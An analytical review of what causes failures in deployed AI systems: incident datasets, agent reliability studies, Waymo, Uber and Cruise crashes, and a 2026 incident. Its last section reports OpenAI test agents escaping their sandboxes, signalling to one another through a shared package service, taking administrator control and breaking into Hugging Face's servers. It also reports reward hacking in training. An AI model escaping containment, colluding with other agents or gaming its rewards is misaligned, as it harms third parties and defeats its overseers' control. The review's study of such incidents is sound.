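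Infrastructure problems, such as worn-out processors, caused 27.2 per cent of these incidents. Configuration caused 24.5 per cent, code bugs 21.5 per cent, incorrect use by customers 14.1 per cent and operation errors 12.7 per cent. About 60 per cent of the incidents fit best under integration, as they involved infrastructure problems, code bugs, or settings that were missing or had become incompatible. The rest involved wrong settings, operation errors or customers' mistakes, so many were probably operator failures. The scheme has no category for organisational failures, but some of the operation errors involved expired credentials, which a reliable renewal procedure would make less common.

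It has no category for the model either. In 14.5 per cent of the incidents the main symptom was invalid output, such as a poor answer to a simple prompt, and the researchers attributed such problems to faulty hardware, wrong settings, code defects or misuse. This is often reasonable for severe incidents, because if a service that worked yesterday produces gibberish for thousands of customers today, something around the model has probably changed. A model's everyday mistakes affect one customer at a time and rarely count as severe incidents, so these records cannot be used to tell whether such mistakes have become rarer.

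The coders agreed closely on root causes (kappa 0.93), but they coded in several rounds and reported the round with the highest agreement, so the scheme looks more reliable than it would be if other people used it. They also assigned each incident to one category even if several fitted. If they had inferred the cause from the repair, they would often have chosen a different category. Code bugs caused 21.5 per cent of incidents, but engineers resolved only 7.6 per cent by changing code, because undoing a recent change or working around the problem was usually quicker.

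After the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, the number of incidents rose to nearly ten times its level in the GPT-3.5 period. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the models' popularity, but they do not say how many requests the services handled, so the rate per request may have risen or fallen. The increase is also hard to interpret because 46 per cent of the services were still in development or preview. Gray excluded new products of this kind from his analysis of Tandem's computers because they failed so often.

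Other collections by engineers also find many causes outside the model. Paul and Nandy cite a 2026 study by Yu and colleagues, which examined 705 failures reported by users of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models and attributed 45.7 per cent to the environment or infrastructure. They also cite Ranganathan and colleagues (2025), who attributed 60 per cent of 156 severe incidents in AI services to the software that runs the models. These results depend on who reported the problems. Many users of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen download the models and run them on their own machines, so they encounter installation problems that users of a hosted chatbot never see.

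### Incidents from courts and regulators

Court cases and regulators' findings contain a different kind of incident. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) collects 36 public incidents from these and other sources, including company post-mortems and press reports. The title refers to failures that occur while every measurement in use looks normal. Bajaj also constructed 14 composite incidents from anonymised company experience, mainly to illustrate categories with few public examples.

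The 36 public incidents comprise 13 failures of safety and compliance, ten of integration, five of evaluation and four of infrastructure, plus four cases of model drift. Model drift here means a change in a model's outputs without any update that its users know about, so cases where a model invents something are counted in other categories. In 2023, a New York lawyer filed a brief citing six court cases that ChatGPT had made up. Bajaj classes this as a failure of safety and compliance because nobody verified the citations before using them, but it was also a model failure, and the lawyer's neglect was an operator failure. If every safety and compliance incident also involved a model failure, at least 17 of the 36 incidents would involve one, compared with the four classed as model drift.

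The sixth category, operational failures, includes missing alerts, absent instructions and warnings sent to the wrong team. It is the category closest to organisational failure, and all six of its incidents are composites. Bajaj found no purely operational incident with enough public documentation to include. This probably reflects the sources, since a tribunal will record what a chatbot told a customer but has less reason to establish whether anyone at the company was responsible for checking its answers. Bajaj says that frequency claims exclude the composites, but calculates each category's share from all 50 incidents. Safety and compliance, for example, accounts for 26 per cent of all 50 incidents but 36 per cent of the public ones.

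Bajaj labelled all the incidents, and one other engineer labelled 20 of them without seeing Bajaj's labels. They agreed on all 20, for a kappa of 1.00, but a sample this small makes it hard to rule out a true agreement rate as low as 86 per cent. Bajaj discloses that the engineer wrote a related paper that Bajaj cites. More importantly, both recognised that two incidents of invented legal advice or citations began with the model, but labelled them by their legal consequences. The labels therefore undercount model failures despite the perfect agreement.

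Analysts can put the same incident in quite different categories. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger false information about bereavement fares, Bajaj attributes the failure to the lack of a check against the airline's policy, not to the model's accuracy. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe it primarily as a technical component failure, a category that combines the model with its data, retrieval and servers. Both descriptions are defensible, but only the first would lead an analyst to record a missing barrier.

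Bajaj found that 53 per cent of the public incidents were silent, meaning that no monitor raised an alert, close to the 51 per cent that Paul and Nandy report from mostly different sources. Five of Bajaj's 19 silent incidents belong to the evaluation category, which is silent by definition, and without that category the share falls to 45 per cent. Similarly, in Microsoft's records, people rather than monitors reported 38.3 per cent of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7 per cent in other services. Any collection that relies on automatic alerts will probably miss many wrong answers.

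### Recordings of agents at work

Researchers can avoid relying on reports by examining traces, the step-by-step records of what agents did. Cemri and colleagues did this in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). According to Paul and Nandy's summary, Cemri's team annotated more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks for running several agents together, and identified 14 failure modes in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of results. Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.88.

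Most failures of design and checking would be integration failures, because people chose how to connect the agents and what to check. Misalignment between agents is harder to classify. If one agent ignores information from another, the model may have overlooked it, or the harness may have passed it on in a confusing form. Traces are good evidence about these details, but they rarely record anything outside the software. A trace of the retailer's agent would include the delete command and perhaps the engineer's approval, but not the managers' decision to waive the second review.

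The cause identified also depends on the rule for choosing a root cause. In *AgentRx* (2026), three annotators marked every failure in a trace, including those from which the agent recovered. The root cause was the earliest failure from which it did not recover. For the retailer, that would be the agent's decision to delete the database, not the excessive credentials, which were in place before the trace began. This rule makes agents look responsible for incidents that a permission limit would have prevented. But marking the recovered failures also provides a record of near misses, which most incident collections lack.

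### Databases of public incidents

The largest collections rely on the news. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor scans reputable media for reports of harm. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar collection, also accept public submissions. The AI Incident Database encourages these with a leaderboard, so the number of incidents it records in a year depends partly on how active its contributors were.

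Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, used both of these databases, which together had 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched for agent product names, a tag that marks incidents with agents, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. Removing duplicates left 950 candidates. They excluded 135 that did not involve a real agent, 52 without an actual failure or harm, and 68 in which the failure did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it, leaving 695 incidents.

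The last exclusion removed incidents that came solely from a company's handling of data, so it removed some organisational causes. Among 280 of the records the search had not selected, 23 met the criteria, which implies that the search missed about 230 relevant incidents, or a quarter of all those in the two databases.

Neither database is close to complete. AIAAIC had 20 incidents with "agent" in their titles and the AI Incident Database had 16, but only six appeared in both. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate animal populations. If the databases had collected their incidents independently, the same method would give a total of about 53 (20 × 16 ÷ 6), of which the two together contain 30. The true total is probably higher because both rely on the press and tend to miss the same incidents, although some of the apparent gap may come from different titles for the same event.

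Wang and colleagues sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of breakdown, with kappas of 0.74 to 0.93 on a sample of 139. In 261 incidents the agent went beyond what the user had asked for, and in 224 the user could not tell where information came from. These categories describe the user's experience, so they cannot be used to recode the incidents by cause. For example, an agent that buys eggs when asked only to find cheap ones has exceeded the request, whether the model misread the request or the harness should have required confirmation before any payment. Knowing an agent's approval requirements and available actions could help to identify integration failures, but Wang and colleagues found that incident reports rarely include these details consistently.

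Journalists also choose which incidents to cover. Suppose model failures and integration failures each cause 1,000 equally harmful incidents in a year. If journalists report one in 20 model failures and one in 100 integration failures, because a chatbot's strange behaviour makes a better story than an expired credential, a database compiled from news reports will contain 50 model failures and ten integration failures. If models fail half as often the next year but journalists report those failures at twice the rate, the database will again gain 50 model failures.

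The databases cannot be used to correct for this because they do not record how often people use each system. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident reports to identify possible causes, not to estimate failure rates, and recommend that registries also publish the number of deployed systems, hours of work or tool calls.

Even a simple count of causes by year would be difficult. The AI Incident Database has several classification schemes, including one for technical causes, but Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody had applied any of them to the whole database. They also point out that a scheme designed for older technology might now put most incidents under "other", while repeatedly revising the scheme would make years hard to compare. It is also unclear whether the same failure in a thousand deployments of one model counts as one incident or a thousand.

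The collections differ in which causes their categories are even able to record.

| Collection | Cases | Can it record a model failure? | Can it record an organisational failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul and Nandy | 150 | Partly, under generation | No, outside its scope |
| Chen and colleagues | Number withheld | No category | No category |
| Bajaj | 36 public, 14 composite | Partly, mainly as model drift | Yes, but it has no public cases |
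| Cemri and colleagues | Over 1,600 traces | Yes, although mixed with integration | No, traces do not show it |
| Wang and colleagues | 695 | Not as a cause | Not as a cause |

The low number of organisational failures in these studies is therefore almost no evidence that such failures are rare. The evidence for integration failures is better, because engineers with access to the systems repeatedly found such failures at several companies and in open-source projects.

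### Have model failures become rarer?

The claim that incidents will shift away from the model assumes that models are failing less often. On a fixed set of tasks they usually are, because higher accuracy means a lower failure rate. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether other aspects of reliability had also improved. They ran 15 models released over 24 months on two benchmarks and calculated twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

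An agent's consistency, as distinct from its accuracy, can be measured by giving it the same task several times and calculating its success rate p. Its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose one model always completes 60 of 100 tasks and never completes the other 40, while a second completes each task 90 per cent of the time. The first is less accurate (60 per cent against 90 per cent) but more consistent (1 against 0.64).

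| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Consistency | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Tasks completed ten times out of ten | 60 | about 35 |

The second model fails only a quarter as often as the first. But a firm that needs the same task done correctly every day might prefer the first, because the firm can find out which tasks to avoid giving it. Models can therefore become more accurate and less consistent at the same time.

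Robustness is an agent's accuracy under difficult conditions, such as reworded instructions or tools that return errors, divided by its normal accuracy. An agent that drops from 90 to 81 per cent scores 0.9, the same as one that drops from 50 to 45 per cent, although the first agent fails far less often in both conditions. Predictability measures whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results.

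Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability had improved only slightly over the 24 months and lagged well behind accuracy. They found similar scores across the leading developers' models and identified consistency and predictability as the main areas needing work. These findings are compatible with the claim that model failures have become rarer on fixed tasks, but they mean that the remaining failures are still hard to anticipate, which makes selective escalation less effective.

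The study has important limits as a test of incidents because it covers only two benchmarks, includes no deliberate attacks, and uses models released before the second half of 2026. Its overall score also leaves out safety, which the researchers report separately because an average would hide rare disasters. The safety measure combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the consequences are. Even on its own, this measure can look reassuring, since an agent that caused the worst category of harm in one task out of 100 would score 0.99.

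People may give better models harder tasks, so the failure rate per task in actual use could stay the same while accuracy on every fixed test improves. Incident collections cannot show whether this is happening without data on how often the models are used. There is good evidence that newer models fail less often at the same tasks, but not that model failures per task in ordinary use have become rare enough for other causes to dominate.

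Unknown kinds of failure may also remain after developers fix the ones they know about. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to limit this risk. It builds on the Good–Turing estimator, which biologists can use to estimate the chance that the next animal they see belongs to a new species. The estimator divides the number of species seen exactly once by the total number of sightings. If a developer runs 2,000 test sessions and sees ten kinds of failure exactly once each, the estimated chance of a new kind in the next session is about 0.5 per cent.

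Li and colleagues' method gives an upper limit on this chance. The limit stays valid however often the developer checks it, so the developer can stop testing as soon as it is low enough. If the tests resemble real use, results from several successive models would show whether unfamiliar failures were becoming rarer, which no incident collection can currently show.

### Does any collection follow one system for long enough?

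*How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020), a review from Google, covers a decade of outages in one large machine-learning pipeline, a system that prepares data, trains models and puts them into use. McGlohon (2021) cites the review in conference slides to support the point that failures are usually not specific to machine learning. The slides list badly validated releases, overloaded servers and unexpected interactions between systems. Underwood (2021) was slightly more cautious in his own slides, writing that machine-learning systems often have the same kinds of outage as other distributed systems, "but not always". He added that the quality of a model is so hard to monitor that many incidents are first detected in public.

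McGlohon's description suggests that causes outside the model were already prominent before today's language models, so it does not support the idea that they became prominent only once models had improved. But it covers the period as a whole, so it does not show whether the causes of the pipeline's failures changed over that time.

A small study would have trouble detecting even a fairly large shift in causes. It would need about 170 incidents from each of two periods to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in integration's share from 50 to 65 per cent. Paul and Nandy have 150 in total, only 53 of them from companies. Chen and colleagues had far more data, covering nearly four years, but they published the number of incidents over time without breaking down the causes by year.

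Microsoft could probably do the necessary study with the records it already has. It would need to apply the same categories throughout, separate mature services from those in preview, and publish each year's causes along with the number of requests. It would also need to add a category for model failures and include a sample of the less severe incidents, where most model failures are likely to be.

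## Causes of crashes and stoppages in driverless cars

Driverless taxis come closer than other AI systems to having the data this kind of study needs, because analysts can calculate their crash rate by distance driven. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

### Crash rates against human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

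| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer | 77% to 85% |

The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's crashes but treat the human rates as exact. The percentages imply about 3, 183 and 80 Waymo crashes, so the figure for serious injuries depends on very few events. Two more serious crashes would reduce the difference from 95 to 91 per cent, and Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" in this category if it cannot obtain the police report. Deaths alone are still too rare to compare. Even 271 million miles without a fatal crash would fall slightly short of the 300 million needed to show a rate below one per 100 million miles.

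Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of the comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in a peer-reviewed journal. They found 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body, independently reached a similar conclusion. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) uses federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and includes only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers. The rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Overall, Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was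 81 per cent lower, almost the same difference as in the company's own analysis.

The exact percentages in this comparison are doubtful. People do not report all their crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32 per cent go unreported. Without that correction, the difference in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so it does not show how the cars compare with a sober, attentive driver. Waymo adjusts for the districts where its cars drive but not for the time of day. These problems seem unlikely to account for a difference this large.

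A more important limit for studying causes is that the comparison covers only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car, and its human benchmark excludes freeways. The crash rate leaves out failures such as illegally passing a school bus or blocking an ambulance.

### Which crashes remain

Waymo's cars avoid some kinds of crash much better than others.

| Type of crash with an injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Share of human crashes | Share of Waymo's crashes |
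|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 39% | 8% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 17% | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 9% | 4% |
| Secondary, following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 5% | 13% |
| All other types | about 303 | about 50 | 30% | 27% |

Waymo's cars have rear-end crashes 48 per cent less often than human drivers do, but these crashes make up almost half of Waymo's total because other types are reduced by a larger percentage. This is an example of the additive pattern in real data, although it compares Waymo's cars with human drivers and not with its own earlier cars.

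Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and these categories do not record who ran into whom. But the figures strongly suggest that in most of Waymo's rear-end collisions, another driver ran into the Waymo car. In a rear-end collision between two cars, one hits the other, so the counted car would have been the one hit in about half of the expected 169 cases, or about 85. Waymo had 88 rear-end collisions, about as many as we would expect if its cars hardly ever drove into anyone but were hit as often as any other car. The airbag data fit this explanation too. Among human drivers, the counted car's own airbag opened in about two thirds of the crashes that set off any airbag. For Waymo the proportion was about one sixth, and front airbags often stay closed in a car hit from behind.

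If this is right, other road users started perhaps half of the remaining injury crashes in these ways alone, even before counting the secondary crashes. The cars may still have contributed, because a car that brakes where no human driver would is easier to run into. The totals cannot show how often that happened.

### Recalls and federal investigations

Waymo filed at least five safety recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, between December 2025 and November 2026. These recalls rarely require a car to return to a workshop, because Waymo owns the whole fleet and can update the software or restrict where the cars drive.

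The driving system combines trained models with conventional software, and public documents seldom distinguish the two. A workable rule is to call wrong behaviour a model failure if the sensors, maps and remote staff gave the car what its designers intended.

| Recall | What the cars did | Most likely class |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | Stopped or slowed, then passed before the bus withdrew its stop sign | Model, or integration |
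| Flooded roads, May 2026 | Detected possibly impassable water and drove on more slowly | Model |
| Freeway construction zones, July 2026 | Drove past closure signs or between cones | Model, possibly with integration |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | Entered closed lanes and continued | Probably model |
| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | Failed to stay stopped for an officer whom something briefly hid | Model |

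Waymo's flood recall is the clearest example of a driverless car making the wrong decision even though its sensors worked. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty car detected water on a road with a 40 mph limit and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo restricted driving in places and weather with a high risk of flooding while it developed a permanent remedy.

The construction-zone recall covers 13 entries into such zones in April and May 2026, 12 of them on two days. In Phoenix, cars did not recognise signs marking a ramp as closed. In the Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones because the software failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists the remedy as software updates and operational changes that better identify planned closures. If Waymo could have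 told its cars about the closures in advance and did not, there was probably an integration failure as well.

Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the problem returned in the autumn, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways throughout the country. None of the 11 incidents caused a collision. Without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove, nobody outside the company can tell whether the June update made these incidents rarer. But the recurrence raises the organisational question of what evidence Waymo required before it let the cars back on freeways.

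The recall for manual traffic control involved a collision. A car had followed an officer's directions before the officer was temporarily obstructed, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

### School buses before and after the repair

Waymo's cars had long had a feature that stops them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the combination could lead a car that had stopped for a school bus to register itself as an obstruction and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. The feature had never caused this before the new release. The case resembles the Mars Polar Lander, except that both parts were inside one driving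 system. It would count as a model failure if that system is treated as a single model, but might count as an integration failure if its parts are considered separately.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025. On 24 November, an NHTSA official emailed the company about a letter from Austin's school district, which had documented 19 violations and wanted the cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. The official asked whether Waymo had complied or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

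The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car met a school bus picking up pupils in Austin at 7.55 am on 12 January 2026. The car correctly stopped, then sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop signs. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

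Here the remote check turned a correct stop into a violation, which fits Hochstein's conjecture about safety features. The agent's answer looks like an operator failure, unless most other agents would have given the same answer. There was probably an organisational cause too, because the agent could not have made this mistake if Waymo had kept its cars off the road at school times, as the district had asked.

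Most of the known violations happened after the repair, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, and in November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the repair was adequate. Waymo said it had received no citations since March. The investigation could show whether the later violations came from the same software fault or from mistakes by remote staff, which cannot be determined from one incident.

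NHTSA is also investigating a collision with a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the child ran out from behind a double-parked car and suffered minor injuries. The agency is examining whether the car was cautious enough for a school area at drop-off time. If the car drove as its designers intended, the fault may lie in what they specified. The documents do not yet show whether anything failed, or which class of cause would apply.

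### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights there. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

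According to Waymo's submission to the state regulator, this worked without notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation began to rise well above their usual volume. Agents took longer to reply, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. At about 5.55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and began to park the cars or call them back.

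Waymo's data recorded nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to Wang (2026), *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*. San Francisco's transport planning agency, SFCTA, describes over 1,500 stalled cars, but this is more likely a count of stoppages, since Waymo had only about 3,000 cars in all its cities two months later. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One stalled car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and in at least one case emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The event that stalled the cars therefore also overloaded the hotline, which was meant as a second way to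 clear them.

A firm can have enough agents on every normal day and far too few on a day like this. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs a minute of help every 100 minutes, at unrelated times. On average, ten cars need help at once, and 20 agents are enough about 99.8 per cent of the time. Then the lights fail, and every moving car needs help every 20 minutes. Requests arrive at 50 a minute, but the agents can answer only 20. The queue grows until about 600 cars are standing still. The other 400 then send 20 requests a minute, so the agents can just keep up, but each car waits half an hour for an answer.

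This problem gets worse as the fleet grows. With only 100 cars, the firm would need five agents to provide the same standard of service on a normal day, because chance variation matters more in a small fleet. In a power cut, the cars would send five requests a minute, which the five agents could handle. A fleet ten times larger needs only four times as many agents on normal days, so it has fewer agents per car when all the cars need help for the same reason. This is consistent with Waymo's explanation that it introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

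Doubling the agents in the example to 40 would still leave about 200 cars waiting five minutes each. Cutting the cars' requests by 60 per cent would let the original 20 agents keep up. Waymo took the second approach, giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. However, a car that sends fewer requests also loses some of the protection that the checks provided.

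The real queue was probably less orderly than the one in the example. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some of the cars were blocking one another. An agent who answers requests in order may release a car that cannot move because the one in front is still waiting. To clear such a jam, someone has to look at the fleet as a whole and decide which car should go first.

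Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a fault in the cars' software. That seems right about the main cause, but the confirmation rule was also an integration failure, because it made the cars depend on staff who could not serve all of them at once. Nothing suggests that individual staff members made mistakes.

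Little is publicly known about staffing. In January, Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo acknowledged only a "small number of instances" in which its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles. At a city hearing in March, its representatives declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars. Waymo had said that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February, or one for every 43 cars, but this figure does not show how many were available on the evening of the power cut.

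### Two earlier cases

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) draws on 48 reports and other documents, including those from the NTSB's investigation.

The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". Each change discarded the record of her movement, which the software needed to predict her path. The software also could not assign a likely destination to a pedestrian outside a crossing. It identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but a function meant to prevent unnecessary hard braking delayed any response by one second. The designers relied on the operator to intervene, so they had decided that the car should not brake hard once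 a crash was certain. Volvo's own emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving.

The operator looked away from the road for about a third of the trip, and records indicate that her phone was streaming a television show. Five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had no system for checking whether operators stayed alert, no dedicated safety manager and no required set of track tests for new software.

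Crashes and stoppages in driverless cars have involved all four classes of failure. In the Tempe crash, the NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety culture as a contributing factor. Laboratory findings on vigilance make the operator's lapse less surprising, though most of them concern people who were trying to pay attention. Macrae sorts the causes into structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural groups, and argues that automation moves human work elsewhere instead of removing the risk of human error. Waymo's cars, for example, have no operator in the driving seat who could be distracted, but they now depend on agents who may be in another state.

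The second case involved Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but also hit her. In a failure of perception, the car's software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and did not detect that she was underneath. The car had stopped, but it was programmed to pull over after some collisions, a safety measure that would have been sensible after an ordinary side impact. As it pulled over, it dragged her about 20 feet.

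Cruise's account of the crash was a third failure. Its staff showed regulators a video but did not tell them about the dragging, and its first written report to NHTSA also left it out. California suspended the company's driverless permits later that month. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators. This organisational failure did not contribute to the woman's injuries, but it could have left the cause uncorrected in other cars.

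### Did the causes change as the cars improved?

These events involve three firms at different stages, so they are hard to read as a single progression. In 2018 Uber was still testing cars with an operator on board, and its software could not recognise a woman with a bicycle. By late 2025 Waymo was running a commercial service without on-board operators, and its cars could cross thousands of dark junctions until the firm ran short of people to answer the cars' requests. Uber's organisational failures were at least as serious as anything documented at Waymo, so there is no sign that organisational causes arose only after the software had improved.

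The crash rates also don't show whether any one firm is making progress, since they have not clearly changed recently. Waymo reported 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers after about 170 million miles, and again after 271 million. The reduction in serious crashes grew from 92 to 95 per cent, but there were so few of these crashes that the change could easily be due to chance. The mix of cities and roads also changed, so a steady percentage might hide real improvement.

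The kind of document affects which causes are recorded at least as much. The NTSB can investigate a company's management, and its work on Tempe identified many organisational failures. A recall report describes a defect in a vehicle. It has a field for the cause, but that field is empty in the reports on school buses, floods and construction zones. The description of the defect sometimes gives a cause instead. Nearly all of Waymo's recalls therefore look like model failures. Incident collections similarly rarely contain causes for which they have no category. The power cut looks organisational partly because city officials held a hearing about how the company had managed it.

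Differences in reporting also prevent a fair comparison between firms. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 89 for Waymo, but only Waymo disclosed its driverless mileage. We therefore cannot tell from these records whether Cruise's cars crashed more often per mile, let alone whether the causes differed.

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, yet wrong decisions by the driving system still account for most of the defects in its recent recalls. This counts against a simple version of the theory, in which model errors stop being the main cause of failure once a system is highly reliable. Several of the defects arose in situations that are rare on ordinary streets, such as floods and closed freeway lanes, which Waymo's cars encountered more often as the company expanded. A firm that keeps taking its cars to new places may continue to find model failures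 even while its crash rate on familiar roads stays low.

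## What investigations of single AI incidents found

Recall notices and database entries usually list only one cause for an incident. A full investigation can identify several causes and the decisions behind them, although one case cannot show how common each cause is. The most detailed investigations of an AI incident so far concern a July 2026 attack in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

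### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task asks an agent to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, or isolated virtual computers. OpenAI did not intend the agents to reach the internet or communicate with one another, but they could install software through an internal package service that many sandboxes shared.

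The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and its accompanying blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for one another in the package service and reached the internet | A team noticed both late in the month |
| 27 June | Probed the internal network | Responders traced an alert to the message board and advised that the test could continue |
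| 4 to 7 July | Overloaded the package service | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control, repaired the service and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board and regained internet access | No known response |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No known response |
| 19 to 21 July | Took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters | An alert led staff to stop the tests, connect the agents with Hugging Face and disclose the incident |

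The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents running on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack, and others running on GPT-5.6 Sol took part. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, still unaware that its own agents were responsible, contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer.

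### Rewards for cheating and tasks no model had solved

Some agents had earned rewards for cheating during training. In one case, OpenAI told an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. Such cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure both became more common over the training runs that led to the research model. During one of these runs, the overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed fairly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

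These rewards are a plausible contributing cause of the attack, but nobody has shown that they were necessary. To find out, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without them and repeat the test. It has not reported doing so, and its blog post says only that the rewards "may have contributed".

The evidence about difficult tasks is stronger. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning.

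At least some of the unsolved tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's developers included them by accident, because it is hard to tell in advance whether a weakness in a program can be exploited. An impossible task is a fault in what the model receives, so this was an integration failure. Attacking another company in response was a model failure, because the agent could have reported that it was stuck.

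Removing all 198 tasks would probably have prevented most of the activity, and the agent that started the main message board was asking for help with an impossible one. But OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and it took only one to start a board. Agents also discussed some solvable tasks, so we can't be sure that an easier test would have prevented the incident.

### What the agents were looking for

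OpenAI invited two outside organisations to study the agents' behaviour: METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, no more than about 6 per cent used the board. The rest did not necessarily refuse to use it, since most of them may never have found it.

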